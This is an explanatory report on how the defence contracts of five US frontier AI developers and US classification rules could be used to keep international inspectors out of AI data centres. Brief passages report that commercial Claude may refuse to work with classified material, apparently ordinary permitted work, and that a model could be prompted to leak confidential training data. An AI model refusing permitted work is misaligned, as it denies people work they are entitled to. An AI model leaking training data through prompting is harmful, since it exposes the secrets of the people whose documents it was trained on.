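# Defence contracts of frontier AI developers as grounds for refusing inspection of their facilities

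## What inspectors of an AI agreement would check, and what a security exclusion is

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) train commercial models and have also worked with the US military, in several cases on classified networks. Both kinds of work depend on data centres, which house the specialised chips used to train and run the models. The overlap between commercial and military work is mostly a domestic American matter at present, but it would become an international one if states agreed to limit or monitor advanced AI and to let outsiders check compliance.

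Suppose inspectors ask the US government for a visit to a data centre where one of the five companies is halfway through training its next commercial model. The government replies that the site also does secret military work, so nobody may come in. That may be true of the whole site, or of only one room in a very large building. The company and the government may also have put the military work there largely so that they could refuse inspection. The inspectors cannot tell from outside, and meanwhile the training run (the weeks or months of computation, on many thousands of chips, that produces or improves a model) continues.

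No international agreement gives anyone a right to inspect AI facilities, so the case is hypothetical. The only evidence of what inspectors would want to see is in proposals, most of them recent, and in the treaties on nuclear, chemical and other weapons that served as their models.

### What there would be to check

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing hardware, and only the hardware is a physical asset. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases its proposals on the fact that states can control chips far more easily than data or ideas about how to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, covers only computation that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Rules at that scale would apply to frontier developers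 but not smaller users. A site of this size also needs a great deal of power, as well as cooling and networking, which makes it hard to hide and an obvious place for inspectors to start.

Baker and colleagues split the inspectors' job into two parts. One part is to check whether the computation a state has declared produced the declared model, and whether that model has the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable score on a test of how much it would help with weapons of mass destruction. The other is to look for anything the state has left out. Inspectors would have to account for all use of the data centres they know about, and then satisfy themselves that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

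Inspectors would probably begin by counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method that states could adopt immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that the declared chips stay where they are. Chips that reported their own location would make these visits unnecessary, but they would first need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for covert data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and such data centres may be difficult to detect.

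Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart discuss a method for this called "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, the inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. One way to check the register is to re-run a sample of the listed jobs in a separate data centre that both sides trust.

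A state could make the inspectors' accounts of chip use unreliable by closing only part of a data centre. Suppose a hall has 20,000 chips, which supply 14.4 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the inspectors can confirm jobs that used 14 million of them, they must judge whether a violation would fit into the remaining 400,000. If the host state then closes off a quarter of the hall as secret, those 5,000 chips supply 3.6 million chip-hours a month, nine times that remainder, and none of it appears in the register. A cluster of 5,000 chips is large enough to matter. Scher and Thiergart use that figure when they warn that several modest clusters could carry out a large training run together, if developers learn to spread training across sites.

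Some checks would require less of the host. Meters could record a site's power use, and devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about limiting bandwidth. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside, which would be enough to answer users' questions but too little to join a training run spread over many sites. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews need no new hardware, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

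Most of the verification equipment is not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade both the chip-based methods and the external devices until research is much further along. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology in the meantime. If they are right, the sooner states want an agreement, the more it will depend on inspectors entering buildings, and the more valuable a right to refuse them entry becomes.

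### Kinds of inspection, and the right to refuse

The inspecting body is the international organisation or foreign state that carries out inspections under an agreement. The choice between them depends largely on how many states have joined. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. On that precedent, an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would station Chinese officials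 at the entrance of an American data centre, which is about the hardest case for a government that keeps secrets there.

A *routine inspection* is a scheduled or periodic check of a facility that the state has declared. The host knows about it in advance and can prepare. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose routine visits to the most important AI sites, relying mainly on continuous remote monitoring between visits.

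A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit that one state requests when it suspects a violation at a site in another. It suits a data centre that nobody declared, or a declared one whose figures look wrong. But a state must be willing to make the accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that formal challenges go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically.

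*Managed access* is inspection under agreed restrictions that protect unrelated secrets. For example, the host may cover equipment or keep the inspectors to a fixed route. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) includes managed access in an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access if the evidence pointed to a breach.

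A *security exclusion* is a provision in a treaty or law that lets a state keep a facility or activity from inspection on national security grounds. Its effect depends largely on who decides whether it applies. Some exclusions set conditions that an outsider can check, whereas a *self-judging clause* leaves the decision to the state that invokes it.

A *security designation* is the state's formal claim that a particular facility or activity falls under the exclusion. The exclusion is in the agreement from the day it takes effect, and an official makes the designation later, for a named building. A *strategic designation* is one made mainly to avoid inspection, when there is little that needs to be kept secret. Its paperwork may look the same as that of any other designation, because only the motive differs.

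Baker and colleagues point out that if a state refuses to cooperate with verification, other states could presume that it has broken the rules, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation, and the agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation. Under a security exclusion, a valid designation removes both possibilities. The state that turns inspectors away is then using a right that all the parties granted it, so the others can infer very little from the refusal.

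The difficult sites are *mixed facilities*, which host both commercial AI work and classified government work. In the United States, a company site may have access to classified information only after the government grants it a *facility clearance*. The classified work may then sit in a *classified enclave*, a separated part of the building or network. A designation limited to the enclave would let inspectors check most of the site, though with the gap in their accounts described above, while a designation covering the whole address would keep them out entirely.

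### Why states want exclusions at all

Some exclusions protect legitimate secrets. Daley writes that a monitor checking only that a training run had stayed below a threshold could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. He notes that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Even a series of routine reports on chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is, and a rival can store the reports and analyse them again when it has better tools.

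Daley's underlying argument comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access that reassures one state about another's compliance can also expose weaknesses to exploit in a later war. This problem is worst where permitted and prohibited activities take place at the same site. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe illustrate this by comparing missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. Inspectors can find an AI data centre as they would a silo, but the equipment inside, like a fermenter, can be used for permitted or prohibited work and may sit among unrelated secrets.

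States have walked away from agreements over inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Inspections were important because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also created an opportunity for espionage. Although this was only one of several disagreements, the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. Negotiators who refuse any security exclusion for AI may likewise end up with an agreement that omits whatever most needs checking, or with no agreement.

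Researchers disagree about whether better technology could make exclusions unnecessary. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that a future treaty may have to cover even those uses. They propose special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, together with one data centre that both sides have examined and that can run checks without revealing the underlying data. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would mean avoiding mixed facilities. Daley accepts the aim but calls it "conjecture" that such monitoring could separate evidence of compliance from everything else when the opponent is a state. He expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying releases less data, and its rival, now less sure of compliance, demands more access. Neither side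 can point to a working system. Until one exists, protecting secret work in a data centre is a legitimate reason to want an exclusion, but governments with something else to hide can also give that reason.

### Where diplomacy stood in late November 2026

Current talks between the United States and China aim at much less than inspection. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence". By mid-November the emergency mechanism was not yet operating, and communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners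 sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to agree on incident notification at most. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The one thing the two leaders are said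 to have settled therefore concerns military use, where a security exclusion would limit inspectors most.

Trump's position is unclear. VOA reported him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yet in November Fox News reported that he said he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

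Other governments have asked for more. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November, countries including Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Canada signed a French-led declaration, as did companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. It commits them to share information and set up early warning of serious incidents, but it is non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but said "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

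## The defence contracts of the five developers, 2024 to 2026

A defence contract gives a government good reason to keep inspectors out of a data centre only if some of the contract's secret work happens there. The US military has mostly bought the use of finished models from frontier developers, and these can run on military networks far from where the companies trained them. But some of the contracts also concern how the companies develop their models, and the government has blacked out parts of those contracts.

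The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grades cloud computing by "impact level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for classified data, as DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains. Level 7 covers the most secret systems, although Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls the term semi-official. Four of the five developers, all but Meta, have agreed to supply models for classified networks.

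| Developer | Date | Customer | Ceiling value | Classification | What the company supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From 2024 | Defence and intelligence agencies, through Palantir and Amazon | Not public | Classified networks | Claude, then Claude Gov from March 2025 |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | July 2025 | The Pentagon's AI office | $200 million each | Some briefings classified | Prototype tools, advice, briefings |
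| OpenAI | Active in March 2026 | US Cyber Command | $3.5 million | Not public | "AI platform training" |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Pentagon | Amends the $200 million agreement | Classified networks | Models and embedded engineers |
| Google | December 2025 | All Pentagon staff | Not public | Level 5 | Gemini on the GenAI.mil platform |
| Google | May 2026 | Pentagon | Not public | Levels 6 and 7 | Models |
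| xAI, through SpaceX | May 2026 | Pentagon | Not public | Levels 6 and 7 | Models |
| OpenAI, xAI | August 2026 | All Pentagon staff | Not public | Unclassified | ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government |
| Meta | From November 2024 | Security agencies and their contractors | None announced | No classified deployment announced | Llama models |

### The four prototype agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon made its first large purchase from the developers through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). On 14 July 2025, the office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). It wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. It became the Superintelligence Office in November 2026, but its programmes and partnerships continue, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI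 office the Superintelligence Office*.

The Pentagon can commit far less than a contract's ceiling, which is only a limit on spending. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement by spring 2026. OpenAI had earned more from a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. That contract was for "AI platform training", which probably means teaching staff to use the software, not training a model.

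Poulson also explains why hardly anyone noticed the Cyber Command deal. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and do not have to appear on the government's main spending website. An inspecting body could not rely on that website to find out which AI companies had defence work.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives the best account of the four prototype agreements. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions.

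All four agreements also contain a clause under which the companies and the Pentagon share information. The companies tell the Pentagon how their best models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and they comment on its plans for adopting AI. Their engineers and policy staff join tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises, and forecast the risks of their own products. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military tasks and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces. Briefings under the agreements can take place in classified settings.

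Some of this language covers the development of models as well as their use. The Pentagon's briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies", and the exchange as a whole is meant to allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If the Pentagon told a company that its model did badly on a military test, and the company trained the next version to do better, a military need would have shaped a commercial training run, even if no secret information had entered the data centre. The agreements allow this, but The Intercept does not report a case of it.

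Later versions of the contracts added deliverables. The government redacted their descriptions before releasing the documents, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so the public does not have a full list of what the Pentagon is buying.

### Anthropic: from first supplier to "supply chain risk"

Anthropic reached classified networks before its competitors, through other companies. In November 2024 it announced an arrangement with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data analysis company with a large defence business. Palantir provided the software platform in which government analysts would use Claude, and Amazon provided the cloud. Claude later became part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform. According to DefenseScoop, Anthropic was then the only developer among the Pentagon's first AI partners with models in the Pentagon's classified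 work.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude was approved for work at Levels 4 and 5. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

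Those two prohibitions caused Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its general platform for unclassified work, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause.

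On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws. Hegseth also cancelled the $200 million agreement, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

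A supply chain designation controls what the government and its contractors may buy, and does not keep inspectors out of a building. Even so, the episode shows that officials can attach a national security label to a company quickly and with little documentation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire rationale was in one four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, called Anthropic's conduct an unacceptable threat on 2 March, then wrote to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here" on a contract. The district court struck down one of the two designations in August, but an appeals court upheld the other in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

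The Pentagon was still removing Claude months after banning it. In March its chief information officer gave departments 180 days to stop using the model. US Central Command still used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Intercept. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Maven had moved months earlier. Some agencies still wanted Anthropic's newest technology during the ban, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model, which is strong at finding software vulnerabilities (Breaking Defense).

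The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), which does not exclude other uses.

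### OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified networks

On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The amendment of that date provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help staff use the system. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government fully redacted. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section. However, The Intercept was still waiting in September for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may contain one.

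OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces these limits to principles the company published in July. The oversight section remains secret, so nobody outside the government and the company can check how the parties enforce the limits.

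OpenAI and the Pentagon also disagree with The Intercept about whether one of the released documents was a final contract. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a version of the contract labelled P00003. A separate document, signed on 6 February, records that both parties agreed to an expanded P00003. OpenAI says that the clause came from an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The clause therefore shows that the Pentagon wanted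 a model that rarely refused requests, but it does not establish that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI on networks at Levels 6 and 7. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight had contracts while others were still settling the details. The department gave neither prices nor starting dates, and DefenseScoop could not establish which companies were already authorised for classified networks. OpenAI said its place on the list referred to the agreement it had made earlier in the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. A person familiar with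 Nvidia's deal told the newspaper that the deal covered the company's Nemotron models and not its chips.

Google was already supplying Gemini to GenAI.mil. In the week of the May announcement, hundreds of its employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, because harmful uses could then happen without their knowledge. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* reports that both Google and OpenAI accepted "any lawful government purpose", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused. Google is the only one of the five that runs a large cloud business for outside customers, so it could host secret military work and train its own models on the same site.

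xAI appears on the May list under the name of its owner, SpaceX. SpaceX was an established defence contractor long before it owned an AI developer. It launches military satellites and sells governments a satellite service called Starshield, and the Pentagon has described its version of xAI's model as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". xAI therefore belongs to a company that already has secret programmes and staff cleared to work on them.

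Common ownership of SpaceX and xAI could make refusing an inspection easier. If SpaceX put rocket or satellite work on a site where xAI also trained models, the government could cite that work as a reason to keep inspectors out, even if the military never used Grok. SpaceX could also decide internally to move secret work into an xAI building, although the government would still have to approve the building. An inspecting body therefore could not judge a refusal from xAI's contracts alone. But common ownership does not by itself mean that the data centres where xAI trains Grok hold any secrets, and a government that relied on it would still have to show what was there.

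ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing, though its approval covers only unclassified work (Tucker (2026), *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). About 1.7 million of the Pentagon's three million staff use the platform, according to TechRadar, for tasks as ordinary as market research and managing supplies. Both models were also being used for secret work by then, since Michael said in September that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either.

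### Meta's different position

Meta had no part in the July 2025 awards and is not among the eight firms of May 2026. In November 2024 it announced that US defence and security agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models. In May 2025 it announced that it would work with Anduril, a weapons company, to develop headsets for soldiers. Making the headsets does not require Meta to run a language model on a secret network.

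Neither of the Pentagon's two announcements points to a classified deployment by Meta. Llama may still be in use on classified networks, because anyone who accepts the licence can download the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. An agency or contractor could copy them onto a classified network and run the model without involving Meta's staff or buildings. On the public record, therefore, Meta has the weakest basis of the five for saying that defence work makes its data centres too sensitive to inspect.

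### Military use and military training

The lawsuits over Anthropic show most clearly where the secret part of such work takes place. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic provides a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model before anyone uses it in operations. After that, Anthropic cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users ask. The model does not learn from its users, and Anthropic can update it only by training a replacement. The secrets are in the questions, documents and answers, which stay with the customer.

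The move away from Claude fits that description. The Pentagon replaced the model in Maven within months and kept using Palantir's platform. If the secret work had depended on Anthropic's own data centres, replacing the company would have been much harder.

Security is a sound reason to exclude inspectors from the place where the military runs a model, but a much weaker reason to exclude them from the place where the company trained that model for all its customers. In a mixed facility, the contract therefore supports closing only the classified enclave to inspectors.

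Adapting a model for the military is harder to classify. Anthropic says it trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than the commercial Claude, which may refuse to work with such material. Anthropic could have done this with invented documents, without using any classified ones. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government are also custom versions. A "minimal refusal" model would have needed similar changes, because refusals come partly from training. Adjusting an existing model usually takes a small fraction of the computation used to train it. Even if the adjustment were secret, it might justify closing a classified enclave to inspectors, but would hardly justify closing a hall of 20,000 chips.

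A developer that trained a frontier model on classified data would have the strongest case for refusing inspection. The finished weights might reveal secrets, and the whole training run would then be classified work. The released contracts do not show whether any of the five does this or plans to. They allow the companies to receive military test data and secret briefings, and the government has withheld the passages that might contain more detail.

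The US government also has an argument against inspection that does not depend on secret data. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic accepted that the company's control over training could put military operations at risk, even though it could not access the model after delivery. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes this as a broad reading of the law, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates. The Pentagon could extend this reasoning to inspectors, arguing that if the armed forces rely on a model, foreign officials should not be in the building where its next version is being trained, because they could learn its weaknesses or interfere with it.

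The risk of interference is real, but the argument would cover every training run whose product the military might later buy. That currently includes nearly all training runs at OpenAI, Google and xAI. The argument also omits how much a rival can already learn about a commercial model by paying to use it. An inspector who counts chips or checks a register of jobs learns little about the model's weaknesses, especially under managed access.

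Cloud companies' defence contracts also matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from these companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are among the eight firms of May 2026. A government could refuse an inspection because of the cloud company's secret work, even at a site where the developer does only commercial training. Anthropic, which has lost its Pentagon contracts, could still be training Claude in a building that the government declares off limits.

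## How a contract makes part of a company's facilities classified

A company can sign a classified defence contract without any classified information entering its buildings. US rules classify information, and they require separate approvals for the company, room, computer network and employee that will handle it. The contract determines which of these approvals the company must get.

### From the contract to the locked room

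When an agreement requires access to classified information, the contracting office starts the process by issuing a DD 254, or contract security classification specification. Separate entries on the form give the level of clearance the company needs, the level of classified material, if any, that it must be able to store at its own site, and the places where the work will happen. The office also ticks boxes for the kind of access. One box is for companies whose staff will see classified information only at a government site or another contractor's site, and another is for companies that will receive, store and produce classified material themselves.

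An inspecting body would learn more from those two boxes than from the value of the contract. For example, OpenAI's amendment of February 2026 provides for its engineers to work inside the military. If only the first box is ticked on the form for that work, the contract gives no reason to treat any OpenAI building as secret. The Intercept's account of the released contracts does not mention these forms, so the public cannot tell which box applies.

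The company then needs a facility clearance under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal regulation for contractors that handle classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that the work requires access to such information. Officials examine who owns the company, whether foreigners could influence it, and whether its senior managers qualify for personal clearances.

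A "facility clearance" is mainly a finding that the government can trust a legal entity, so the term is misleading. The clearance does not make the premises government property, and the company needs a further approval before it may store classified information there. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance is therefore not evidence that its data centres hold classified information. A clearance held by SpaceX also does not automatically extend to a separate company that it owns.

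If secret work must be done on the company's premises, officials approve the specific room, including its walls, locks and alarms. The most sensitive intelligence requires a room that an intelligence agency has accredited. The computers need a separate authorisation, which describes the system's boundary, including which machines belong to it and what they connect to. This description is the closest thing in US practice to a map of the classified enclave, and it does not cover the commercial hall next door.

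The last approval is for employees, who each need a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that a specific government task requires the information. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, so a developer that made its main training hall secret would shut out many of its own researchers.

Foreign inspectors would not meet these conditions either, but the US government could still let them in. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which contains the main rules on classification, allows agencies to share classified information with foreign governments in certain circumstances, including when the President directs it. For this purpose, the order treats an international organisation of governments as a foreign government. Keeping inspectors out of an enclave would be a policy choice, because the government's secrecy rules do not require it.

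### What officials may classify

Almost all US classification is based on that order. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act governs, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* explained in September 2026.

The order appears to be still in force, without amendment since Barack Obama signed it. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, submitted its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) under the order. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) discusses reform but mentions no replacement. The oversight office's web page *ISOO Reports* adds "as amended" when it cites an older order on industrial security but not when it cites this one, which suggests,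 but does not prove, that no president has amended it.

Officials may classify information only if it meets four conditions:

1. An official with written authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
3. It falls into one of eight categories. They include military plans and operations, intelligence activities, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations.
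4. The official expects its disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

If the official has significant doubt about whether to classify information, they must not classify it. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security must not be classified.

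As written, these prohibitions would rule out many strategic designations. A ratified treaty is part of US law, so an official who classified a training run to hide a breach of the treaty would arguably be concealing a violation of law. But the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. Officials who break its rules face penalties up to removal, but the executive branch decides whether to impose them. People who lawfully hold the information may challenge its classification, and foreign inspectors would not be among them.

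Much classification happens without a new decision by a senior official. Employees, including a contractor's, can instead make a "derivative" decision by copying the marking from existing classified material or following a written guide. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. An engineer who quotes a secret file in a test report has produced a secret report, so the amount of classified material at a company can grow steadily after one early decision.

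A company's employees can also make information secret temporarily. If one of them produces something that seems to need classification, the company must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The limits on classification still apply, but a short-notice inspection could end before the agency decides.

### Which parts of an AI company qualify

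The table applies the order's conditions to the things that inspectors of an AI agreement would most want to see.

| Part of the company | Can officials classify it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a commercial model | Ordinarily no | The company owns them and made them for its customers |
| Weights of a version tuned on secret data | Yes | The company made them for the government, and they may reveal the data |
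| Prompts and outputs in secret work | Yes | They contain or reflect secret documents |
| Number of chips on a commercial site | Ordinarily no | It is the company's own business information |
| Number of chips in an enclave | Sometimes | It may reveal a military or intelligence capability |
| Power use of a whole site | Ordinarily no | The company and its electricity supplier hold the figures |
| Power use of an enclave over time | Sometimes | A sudden rise may reveal an operation |
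| The building | No, but plans of its secure rooms may qualify | The order covers information, not structures |

The commercial weights are the most important entry. When the Pentagon installs a model on a classified network, it controls its own copy, and the company keeps an identical one that it sells to everyone else. To classify the company's copy, the government would have to claim that it controls that copy too. The order does not define "control", which leaves some room for argument. The claim would be stronger if the government directed the training, for example under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

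The government can also hold secrets about a model it does not own. Under a presidential order of June 2026, several agencies must build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The National Security Agency will use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model's score could then be secret while its weights remained private property. Inspectors who had to confirm that a model was not too dangerous might be unable to see the US results, in which case they would need their own test.

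Tuning a model on secret data changes the status of its weights because the model can repeat what it learned. German (2026) writes in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that an outsider with the right prompts might extract the contents of any confidential file used in training. Intelligence agencies have another reason to avoid such tuning, because they let analysts see only the secrets their work requires, and a model trained on everything could reveal any secret to any analyst. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, told German.

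Agencies therefore often keep the documents outside the model, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An analyst who works on Iraq might ask how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a protected library that holds only documents she may read, then passes the relevant extracts to a commercial model on a secure server. The model writes the answer, and many such systems then delete the exchange. None of the secret text enters the model's weights or reaches the company's training site.

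That could change, as German also mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data. The computers used for this would need authorisation for classified work, and the resulting weights would probably be secret too.

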